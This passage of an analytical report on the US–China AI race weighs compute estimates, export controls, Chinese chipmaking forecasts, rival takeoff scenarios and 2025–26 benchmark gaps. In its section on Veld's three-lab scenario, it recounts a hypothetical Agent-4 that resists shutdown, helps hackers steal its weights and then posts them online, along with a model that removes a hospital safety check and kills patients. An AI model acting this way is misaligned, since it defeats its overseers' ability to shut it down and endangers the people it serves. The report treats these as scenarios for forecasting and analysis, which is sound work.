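By the formula above, a lead of 12 to 24 months would require the leading American project to have about 3.4 to 11.6 times as much compute as the leading Chinese one. Anthropic cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it cut off Chinese access to American chips. That would give a lead of almost two years if the top lab in each country had the same fraction of its country's compute. But pooling compute within China would matter almost as much as export controls. If China pooled two thirds of its compute and the American leader had just over a quarter of America's, the ratio would fall to about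 4.4 and the lead to 14 or 15 months.

Anthropic wants a long lead so that democracies can set the rules for AI, keep a military advantage and negotiate with Beijing from a position of strength, including on safety. It also expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models without proper checks, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. But in the good future it describes, American labs don't slow down. They keep releasing much more capable models, and several still compete at the frontier. A two-year lead over China would not reduce that competition.

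Anthropic has a commercial interest here. Chinese labs sell cheap alternatives to its models, it accuses several of them of copying Claude, and the policies it recommends would hold them back or help American companies sell abroad. Its figures on chips mostly come from other analysts, and independent estimates support them. Its choice of the two futures is more open to suspicion. It mentions an agreement with China only as something that American dominance might make easier, and neither future has both countries accepting limits first.

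### What China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Analysts often compare chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By that measure, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the figure is only 6%.

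The main obstacle is memory. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) had already identified it as the bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the US restricted sales at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

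Chinese memory production is growing fast, but weaker processors would then hold Huawei back. Counting only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200 times in total compute. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but the gap in compute per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. Even smuggled memory equal to ten times Huawei's domestic supply, an implausible amount, would raise its compute output that year to only 11% of Nvidia's. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of work, but Huawei would still deliver only about 3% as much as Nvidia in 2028.

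These figures compare only two companies. China has other chip designers, and Google and Amazon also make chips for American labs. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that Chinese factories could close the gap by 2028.

Some readers objected that Dean's forecast ignored Chinese production. In April 2025 Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its chips closely enough to work on one task. Nvidia's equivalent links 72. China had not had this kind of system before. Takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on such systems because they are needed to run very large models quickly. By one estimate, Huawei also had enough parts for about 1.1 million chips. A single developer with all those chips could in principle have matched the largest American data centre planned for summer 2026.

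The objectors had a point about how Dean built the forecast. He modelled production at TSMC and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and included Chinese chips only when dividing up the world's compute, where he said they would be about three years behind Nvidia's. Dean replied that he had still allowed for all the chips China would make, buy or smuggle. He said that CloudMatrix gave about half as much compute for the money and that Chinese companies were investing a quarter to a fifth as much, so a China that relied on CloudMatrix would add only an eighth to a tenth as much compute as America.

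Later evidence mostly supports him. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the chip used in CloudMatrix found processors from TSMC and memory from Korea. CloudMatrix therefore showed that Huawei could design a serious competitor to Nvidia's systems, but not that China could manufacture it. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. At that size, data travelling between distant chips has to share connections that may become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the system performs under that congestion.

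Software is another weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. But export controls give Chinese labs a reason to fix such problems. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the controls have sped up the spread of Chinese chips, which now run popular models and have begun to train new ones. Better software would let China get more from each chip, though it would not supply the missing memory.

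### When China could catch up on chipmaking

Processors are hard to improve because of the photolithography machines that print them, which use light to transfer circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and none has gone to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, also mainly from ASML, to make chips of roughly the generation TSMC introduced in 2018.

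In the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026), Dean and two colleagues try to estimate when China could do without ASML. They use two methods. The first starts from the date China began developing a technology and adds the time the global industry took to develop it. The second matches China's best prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there. For example, China's 2025 EUV prototype resembles demonstration machines that ASML had between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began using ASML's EUV machines for its 5-nanometre chips in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. By this method, China would reach the same stage between 2037 and 2039.

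| Chinese machines in large-scale commercial use | Global industry's pace | ASML's pace from a similar prototype |
|---|---|---|
| DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV machines good enough for 5-nanometre chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

Both methods rely heavily on the history of one company. China could be faster because it knows which approaches worked, and because it can steal designs, hire ASML's former engineers and spend state money without waiting for a profit. It could also be slower, because its suppliers have less experience and its chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic machines. The AI Futures Project considers AI's effect on this research very uncertain. AI that sped up chipmaking research might bring these dates forward by years, though testing materials and machines would still take time.

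More optimistic dates often refer to a stage before large-scale production. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing wants its EUV prototype to produce chips by 2028, but that Reuters' sources think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took more than a decade to go from a demonstration machine to large-scale production.

The forecast strengthens the case for an American lead. When Dean answered the objection about CloudMatrix, he said China had a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, partly because it might have mastered EUV by then. A year later, he and his colleagues forecast that China would reach commercial EUV in the late 2030s. Before that, China could still make large numbers of older chips on its imported machines, about 180 of which arrived between 2021 and 2024. Chinese production may therefore still start to matter in the early 2030s, but the chips would be several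 generations old.

### The chips China buys and rents

China can also use chips made elsewhere, and American policy on selling them has gone back and forth. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations says the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, a chip already approved for China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could cut that to 1.2 to 6.7 times.

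One forecast predicted that China would acquire compute equivalent to about 800,000 H100s in 2026, with 60% coming from legally imported H200s and a quarter from Huawei, but Beijing then held up the imports. By November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them.

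An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes Beijing's restrictions to a wish to depend less on American technology. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* explains that many in China worry Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

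In *AI 2027*, China's leader commits the country's resources to AI in mid-2026. The real Chinese government spent that year turning away chips its companies wanted. Turning them away makes sense for a government preparing for a long competition, but not for one that expects takeoff within a year or two. China's chip shortage is therefore partly its own choice, which it could reverse if it came to see the race as urgent and America still allowed the sales.

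Nobody knows exactly how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates, one based on supply and one on demand, which both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Their agreement depends on an assumption in the demand-side estimate, which starts with a minimum of 558,000 and assumes that China uses only 20% of its total capacity. If China used 40%, the total would be 1.4 million.

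King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60%. If none of this is already in the 2.8 million, the total would be about 4.5 million. Dean expected the world to have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so China would have 7% without rented chips and 11% with them. Both are below the 15% in *Why America Wins*, and the true share may be lower still, because Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is almost as large as Dean's forecast for the world total.

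Since 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 H100s. A frontier lab needs many times that. The bureau decides each application individually, and data centres that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also tightens chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, to prevent diversion to China.

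The best evidence of how much this might delay Chinese labs comes from the labs, through anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, a Beijing lab that trains mostly on rented overseas chips, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027, about six months later than its usual schedule suggests. A single delay of that length would match the upper end of the lag that the AI Futures Project forecast for China as a whole. Z.AI, another Chinese lab, may have to postpone its next flagship into 2027, partly because American companies have made distillation harder.

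Other Chinese labs might lose less. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than their competitors do. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the labs that rent computing power overseas fall back, one that uses domestic chips may become China's leader, and the country's lag would grow by less than Moonshot's. Labs can also protect their research by serving fewer customers. When Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described the shortage in 2025, the main effects were slow responses and limits on use, and Chinese companies kept training strong models.

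The rule might not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had urged Congress to pass a law giving it the authority. The bureau could also approve many of the licences. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe.

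Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, while the switch to domestic chips makes Chinese labs harder to cut off later. A takeoff in 2027 or 2028 would come midway through that switch, when Chinese labs had too few Huawei chips and less access to Nvidia's. If takeoff came in the 2030s, they would have had years to adapt and would rely less on technology that America could withhold.

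## The case for a tighter or more crowded race

Export controls may hold China back, but they don't give any American lab a lead over the others. Some critics of *AI 2027* think its worst mistake about competition was putting one American company months ahead of the rest. Others think it underrates China, especially if takeoff comes after 2030.

### One front-runner or several

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms, speaking only for himself, explains where he expects events to differ from the scenario. He agrees with much of it, and his most likely date for humans losing control to AI is 2028. But he thinks it is very wrong to imagine a single front-runner whose competitors are three or more months behind, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are within "spitting distance" of one another. When OpenBrain, the scenario's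 leading lab, has Agent-2 in January 2027, he expects its competitors to be training similar models less than two months behind.

Harms attributes this closeness to "slipstream effects". Researchers change employers and take what they know with them, despite non-disclosure agreements. They also publish results and talk at parties, and some of them spy. He points out that OpenAI was once clearly ahead but no longer was by 2025.

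The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that a very fast takeoff would turn a small lead in time into a big gap in capability. But that gap wouldn't give the leader more time to pause, because a competitor one month behind and moving at the same speed would still reach the leader's current position in a month, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. If the leader gave up a third of that lead for safety, as Kokotajlo's audience expected, it would slow down for ten days.

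Gatlen, who wrote another response to the scenario, finds it inconsistent. Small leads are supposed to become huge ones quickly, yet a Chinese project is still close to OpenBrain when Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer are. In the story, DeepCent stole Agent-2, which explains how China got close but not why the American companies fell behind. They hire from the same pool of people as OpenBrain, and by Dean's forecast Google alone would have more compute than the whole Chinese project.

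Gatlen adds that no company can quickly multiply its supply of elite researchers, which should keep the labs close until AI replaces those researchers. He also doubts that a president would anger Google, Meta and Elon Musk by favouring one of their competitors, as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* requires.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have since conceded much of this. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose a single leader in early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. By publication they could see the race tightening, but changing the number of companies would have meant changes throughout the story. He now expects a close race and thinks the team could have predicted it, because OpenAI had led mainly by being the first to use much more compute, and its lead was likely to shrink once other companies had large amounts too. Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's December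 2025 update that he still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two slower, but without a company as far ahead as OpenBrain.

Lifland thinks a closer race could be worse in one way, because companies that don't trust each other would be racing each other as well as China, but it would make it less likely that one company ends up with all the power. The government could undo that advantage. If officials used one company's AI for everything and did what its chief executive wanted, that company could probably crush competitors whose models were nearly as good.

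Harms expects fiercer competition than *AI 2027* shows but slightly slower progress, because he thinks research will run into bottlenecks sooner. He thinks September 2027 is too early for Agent-4, partly because he expects trouble around Taiwan to disrupt the chip supply.

### How followers catch up

A follower can learn a lot from what the leader makes public. Papers show which ideas worked and save others from repeating the failures. Competitors can also distil a released model or use it as a research assistant. If the leader stops publishing and keeps its newest models internal, followers can no longer learn from those models in these ways. A follower that relied only on copying released models would then lag by the leader's release delay plus the time needed to make the copy. If the leader waits five months to release a model and copying it takes two, the follower is seven months behind.

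Open weights help more than distillation, since the follower gets the model itself. But the company that publishes them is usually not the leader. When Gatlen wrote, he put Meta's and other open models perhaps a year behind the best closed ones. Open weights therefore keep followers from falling too far behind but don't let them catch up. Harms also doubts that China would use up valuable spies to steal a model like Agent-1 or Agent-2 if Meta or someone else might soon release something similar for free. Gatlen thinks waiting could leave China better placed for a bigger theft later, when the weights are worth more.

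Hiring the leader's researchers still works when the leader keeps its models secret, because they know about unreleased work too. It would probably become less useful during takeoff. If AI makes a year's progress every week, as Agent-4 does, much of what a departing researcher knows will be out of date before the new job starts. Governments can also restrict which researchers leave and whom they talk to.

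Spies can get around secrecy, but stolen algorithms may not be enough to reproduce a model. In one branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario by Dean, Chinese spies obtain the leading American company's exact algorithms and code. China still can't reproduce the company's model, which trained for more than six months on data from its users. Stealing the weights would give China the results of that training, but the company guards its development data centres well. Chinese hackers have better access to the data centres around the world that serve its customers, so they have no quick way to steal the model until the company releases it. Keeping a model internal therefore protects it from theft as well as distillation in this story. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China steals Agent-2 even though OpenBrain has never released it.

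Harms and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how long a leading lab could keep its progress secret. Harms thinks that labs will keep releasing models to attract staff and investors, and that people in Silicon Valley like talking about their successes too much to hide them. The AI Futures Project thinks private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the year or so that takeoff lasts. It cites Safe Superintelligence, a startup valued at $30 billion without having made a product.

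The AI Futures Project may be right about the money, but secrecy does little against a competitor that is about to make the same discovery. Harms imagines OpenAI withholding an Agent-2 from January 2027 and Google DeepMind releasing an equivalent in May. Secrecy does more to slow a distant follower that depends on copying, so it would probably widen the gap between America and China more than the gaps among American labs.

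Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that competitors can and will replicate advanced AI, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That is a good reason to doubt that any lead would be permanent. But takeoff in *AI 2027* takes far less than four years, and a rival that took that long to catch up would not influence whether the leader paused.

### Three American labs a month apart

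Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) describes a possible crowded American race. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. Veld also assumes that Agent-4 resists when its developers try to shut it down.

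Executives in this story argue about whether to use their chips for research or for customers. They choose customers because the companies need money for more data centres. The public therefore sees powerful AI, and some of its failures, earlier than in *AI 2027*. In one case, NeuroMorph's model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. By the time someone leaks the evidence against Agent-4, people are already angry about AI, and Congress has funded more safety research.

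The two followers merge in October because they are losing ground and distrust OpenBrain. The White House orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other. It then shuts down Agent-4, judging it more likely than not to be misaligned. In *AI 2027*, the company that shut down Agent-4 had to train a weaker replacement. Here the government can keep using Elara-3 while experts check it, so it loses less by stopping the most dangerous lab when there are several.

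But the shutdown comes too late to keep Agent-4 out of China. Expecting trouble, it has already let Chinese hackers steal its weights, and it has helped improve DeepCent's model enough for China to take the lead in November. Agent-4 then posts its weights all over the internet, and more than a dozen governments start using it. A company may therefore fail to keep a model secret if the model helps leak its own weights.

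The United States narrowly regains its lead after moving most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits one of Elaris's data centres, and Russia and China threaten nuclear retaliation if American progress continues. The AIs negotiate a settlement among themselves, and governments sign a treaty that shuts down about 90% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2028. Humanity survives, but the misaligned AIs get three quarters of outer space.

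Kokotajlo found the politics a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. The story is weak evidence that a crowded race is safer. It ends fairly well because one of the three labs succeeds at alignment, which Veld thinks is easier than his colleagues do. Veld also gave little weight to the risk that racing would make the labs more careless, reasoning that OpenBrain spent only 3% of its compute on alignment in the original.

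### If takeoff waits until the 2030s

Harms thinks China could be level with America, or even ahead, by August 2027. He expects its researchers to have better algorithms by then, despite their shortage of chips, after the government spends about six months bringing the labs together. That effort would have to start by about February 2027, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project saw no sign of it. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025) suggests that China could overtake America without merging its labs, because Chinese companies compete fiercely, release open weights and learn quickly from one another.

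Most arguments for a strong China depend on a later takeoff, however. Dean, who forecast compute for *AI 2027*, explored one in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), which he posted under the name romeo. He wrote it over three Sundays and warns that it isn't very well researched, but the scenario was close to what he expected at the time.

In Dean's story, American companies spend the late 2020s competing for users. More users bring in more money and data, which improve the next model, so a few giants pull away from everyone else. In late 2026 China realises how far behind its chips are and triples its subsidies for the industry to about $120 billion a year. By about 2029 it leads America by a factor of five in energy, talent and robots, but trails by the same factor in capital and compute. In 2032 it has 200 million robots to America's 40 million. The robots matter because they can build and staff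 chip factories.

The superhuman coder arrives in January 2033, and the scenario then branches depending on what researchers discover next. In the fast branch, an American company invents algorithms that learn from about a thousandth as much data, and two other American companies are two months behind. The company spends about two months working out how to make its next AI love humans, then starts training in July because it fears that its rivals have found or stolen the same algorithms. The AI is superintelligent by the end of the summer. It loves humans for a while, but its values drift, and about a century later it converts the solar system into something it prefers.

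The race among American companies limits caution in this branch. China has little influence, because it can't copy the leader's model in time.

In the slow branch, the discovery is a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Progress depends on how many AIs are gathering experience, and China can use its robots for that. Chinese spies hear of the discovery early, and several companies in both countries invent it independently within a few months. By early 2034 China is also ahead in chip production. American companies still spend two to three times as much on AI chips as Chinese companies do. But they pay $2,500 for the computing power of one H100, while Chinese companies pay $500, so China gets roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as much compute.

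Much of that advantage comes from high American prices rather than Chinese manufacturing. Dean estimates that the American chip costs $1,000 to make and that the rest of its price is profit along the supply chain. If the chips were sold at cost, the same American spending would buy 1 to 1.5 times as much compute as China's. A government afraid of losing the race would have a strong reason to reduce those profits.

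In the story, America tries sabotage instead. China retaliates and blockades Taiwan, which cuts America's supply of new AI chips by 40%. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, with America four months behind, and soon controls the world. Dean estimates that the step from the superhuman coder to superintelligence would normally take about 18 months in this branch, but it takes 29. If sabotage accounts for the difference, rivalry lengthened this takeoff by about 11 months.

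Dean explains that a fast takeoff favours America because America starts with more compute, while a slow one gives China time to build chips and use its robots. He also thinks a slow takeoff gives developers longer to learn how to control AI, which is why humans keep control in the branch where China wins. Takeoff speed therefore affects how close the race is, just as the closeness of the race affects takeoff speed. A forecaster who expects a slow takeoff has reason to expect a stronger China, even if they don't think rivalry changes the speed.

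The weakest part of the story is probably its dates for Chinese chipmaking. In it, China has its own machines for mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2027 and its own EUV machines in 2031. Dean said in the same post that experts had already made him more cautious, and he now gave only about a 30% chance of progress that fast. The forecast he published with two colleagues in June 2026 puts the first milestone in 2032 or later and the second in 2037 or later. If that is right, China would still be well behind on chips in 2034, unless AI greatly speeds up the research.

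*Europe 2031*, a five-year scenario about European decline, has a similar division of strengths. America leads in AI for mental work and China in AI for physical work, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. Early in the story, Europe mistakes DeepSeek's success for proof that catching up is cheap and that compute hardly matters. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, summarises the choice Europe ends up with as becoming an American protectorate, turning to China or fading into irrelevance.

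### What the revised dates mean for China

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved into the period when China might be strong, then mostly back out of it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029. Lifland's was mid-2032, by which time America's advantage in chips would be fading. Lifland also gave a 40% chance that superintelligence would take more than three years after coding was automated. Counting from his median, that would put superintelligence after mid-2035 and give China more time.

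In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought the dates forward. Lifland's median moved to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028, mainly because AI was getting better at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also thought full automation would require AI to complete tasks that take humans one year, down from three. On his dates, takeoff would begin during China's chip shortage, while on Lifland's, a slow takeoff would still last into the years when the shortage might ease.

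The August 2026 update made the dates slightly earlier again and added two more ways of calculating them. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. That gives

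5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or about May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

The same update made takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better algorithms. The earlier start helps America and the longer takeoff helps China, but both changes were small.

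The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so any deliberate slowdown would make the later dates more likely. Those dates are possible even without a slowdown. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, gave a 60% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That leaves a 20% chance of a takeoff later than the one in Dean's story.

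Veld expects much of his scenario to happen the same way in 2030 or 2035, because he thinks its course depends more on how fast takeoff goes than on when it starts. That seems right for the race among American labs, which would share the same suppliers and compete for the same staff in either year. It is less convincing for China, whose access to chips could change a lot between those years.

### The scenarios compared

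| Scenario | Takeoff dates | Gap among American labs | Gap between America and China | Length of takeoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | March to December 2027 | 3–9 months in late 2025; about 6 in July 2027 | China 2 months behind in September, 3 in November | 9 months | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | March 2027 to April 2028 | As above, until the government merges the labs | China level in December 2027, then slightly behind | 13 months | World government under American control |
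| Harms's version | 2027 to 2028 | Less than 2 months | China possibly level or ahead by August 2027 | Slightly longer than in *AI 2027* | Humans lose control, mostly in 2028 |
| Veld's three labs | 2027, then halted by treaty | 1 month | China over 6 months behind until it steals weights; briefly ahead in November | Superintelligence not reached before the treaty | Humans keep Earth and a quarter of space |
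| Dean's story, fast branch | January to late summer 2033 | 2 months | China behind; months not stated | About 8 months | AI's values drift and it eventually destroys Earth |
| Dean's story, slow branch | January 2033 to June 2035 | Not stated | China 4 months ahead | 29 months | China controls the world and most of space |

The length of takeoff in these stories doesn't correspond to the size of the gap between competitors. Dean's two branches begin in the same month with the same companies, but one takeoff lasts more than three times as long as the other because researchers discover different algorithms. Harms's scenario has a tighter race than *AI 2027* but a slightly slower takeoff.

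The stories are also not independent. Everyone in the table except Harms worked on *AI 2027* or had help from people who did, and Harms was responding to it. All the stories assume that Chinese spies or hackers will obtain American algorithms or weights. A forecaster who expected American labs to keep their secrets would put China further behind in most of these stories, but would have less reason to change the gaps among the American labs.

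## How far apart the labs and the two countries were in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind it in late 2025, and China six months behind in mid-2026. Analysts have since tested enough real models to check both figures, but in 2026 some thought China had closed the gap, while others put it at eight months. They disagree mostly because they use different tests and different ways of turning scores into months.

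### A lead of 2.7%

The smallest estimate comes from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, which wrote in its 2026 AI Index that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" (Stanford HAI, 2026). According to the figures behind this claim, reported in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026, compared with an American lead of more than 300 points in May 2023.

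The points come from Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a model that is D points ahead should win this share of votes, leaving ties aside:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For 39 points that is 56%, so users would still prefer the Chinese model 44% of the time.

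The percentage lead means less than the lead in points because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the 2.7% lead would become about 8%, even though the votes hadn't changed.

Votes can also hide large differences on hard tasks. Suppose that the better model wins every vote on the hardest tenth of questions, and that users split evenly on the rest because both models answer them well. The better model then wins

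0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55%

of votes, which is a lead of only 35 points. So a 39-point lead could mean that the two models are almost equally good at everything, or that one of them can't do the hardest tenth of the work at all. That tenth matters most for takeoff, since AI research is hard.

### From scores to months

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers, make it easier to test AI models on hard work. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract puzzles and mathematics.

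CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school exams that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(δ−θ))

CAISI gives each of the five subjects equal weight and rescales the models' abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task where GPT-5.5 had an even chance, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. To estimate the lag in months, CAISI looked for an older American model with a score similar to DeepSeek V4's and found GPT-5, which had come out eight months before DeepSeek V4.

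DeepSeek's own report implied a lag of only two months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both sets of results could be accurate, because the gap varies by test. V4 scored 97% on one mathematics test where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but a test on which every good model gets nearly full marks can't show how far apart they are. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, where V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

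CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to general ability, because the agency chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and developers can't train on its private tests. But outsiders can't check those tests, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda. Its next estimate of the lag was smaller, though. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

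Britain's AI Security Institute got similar results. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

Chinese models don't always do worse than American ones on tests they couldn't have seen. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in newly built web applications and asked seven models to find them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five American models. However, A Security didn't test any Anthropic models, and two of the American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were no longer their makers' best.

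### Why one gap gives two answers in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, an American company has made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Dividing a gap in points by the usual rate of progress gives another estimate of the lag. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a seven-month lag should equal a gap of about 8 points. But it also found that the best open-weight models had been 8 points behind since January 2026, and put their average lag at only four months.

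This is probably because the best score rises in jumps. Suppose the leader went from 150 to 158 four months ago and a follower now reaches 151. No model had reached 151 before that jump, so the follower is four months behind, counting back to the first model that reached its score. It is also 7 points short of the leader, which would take six months to cover at the usual rate. Counting back therefore tends to give a shorter lag than dividing the point gap by the usual rate. Neither method is wrong, but people who compare a lag from one with a lag from the other may mistake the difference for a change in the race.

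Epoch AI's four-month and seven-month averages cover different models and periods. Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so China's lag early that year was probably closer to four months than to seven.

### Popular with users, months behind on hacking

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which within hours became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 published benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

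A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 never built the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in at a company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

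Kimi K3 scored 32% on the Chrome test overall. Opus 4.8 had scored 38% in CAISI's testing earlier that month, although Arena's voters ranked it below K3. Part of the contrast is that voters were choosing between answers to everyday questions, which gave them no way to notice K3's weakness in the skills the Chrome test measures. The institutes also turned off the American models' outer safeguards, so they were comparing the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get.

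### Sixty-five against forty-seven

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured a much wider gap by November 2026. Its Intelligence Index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's newest model first, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

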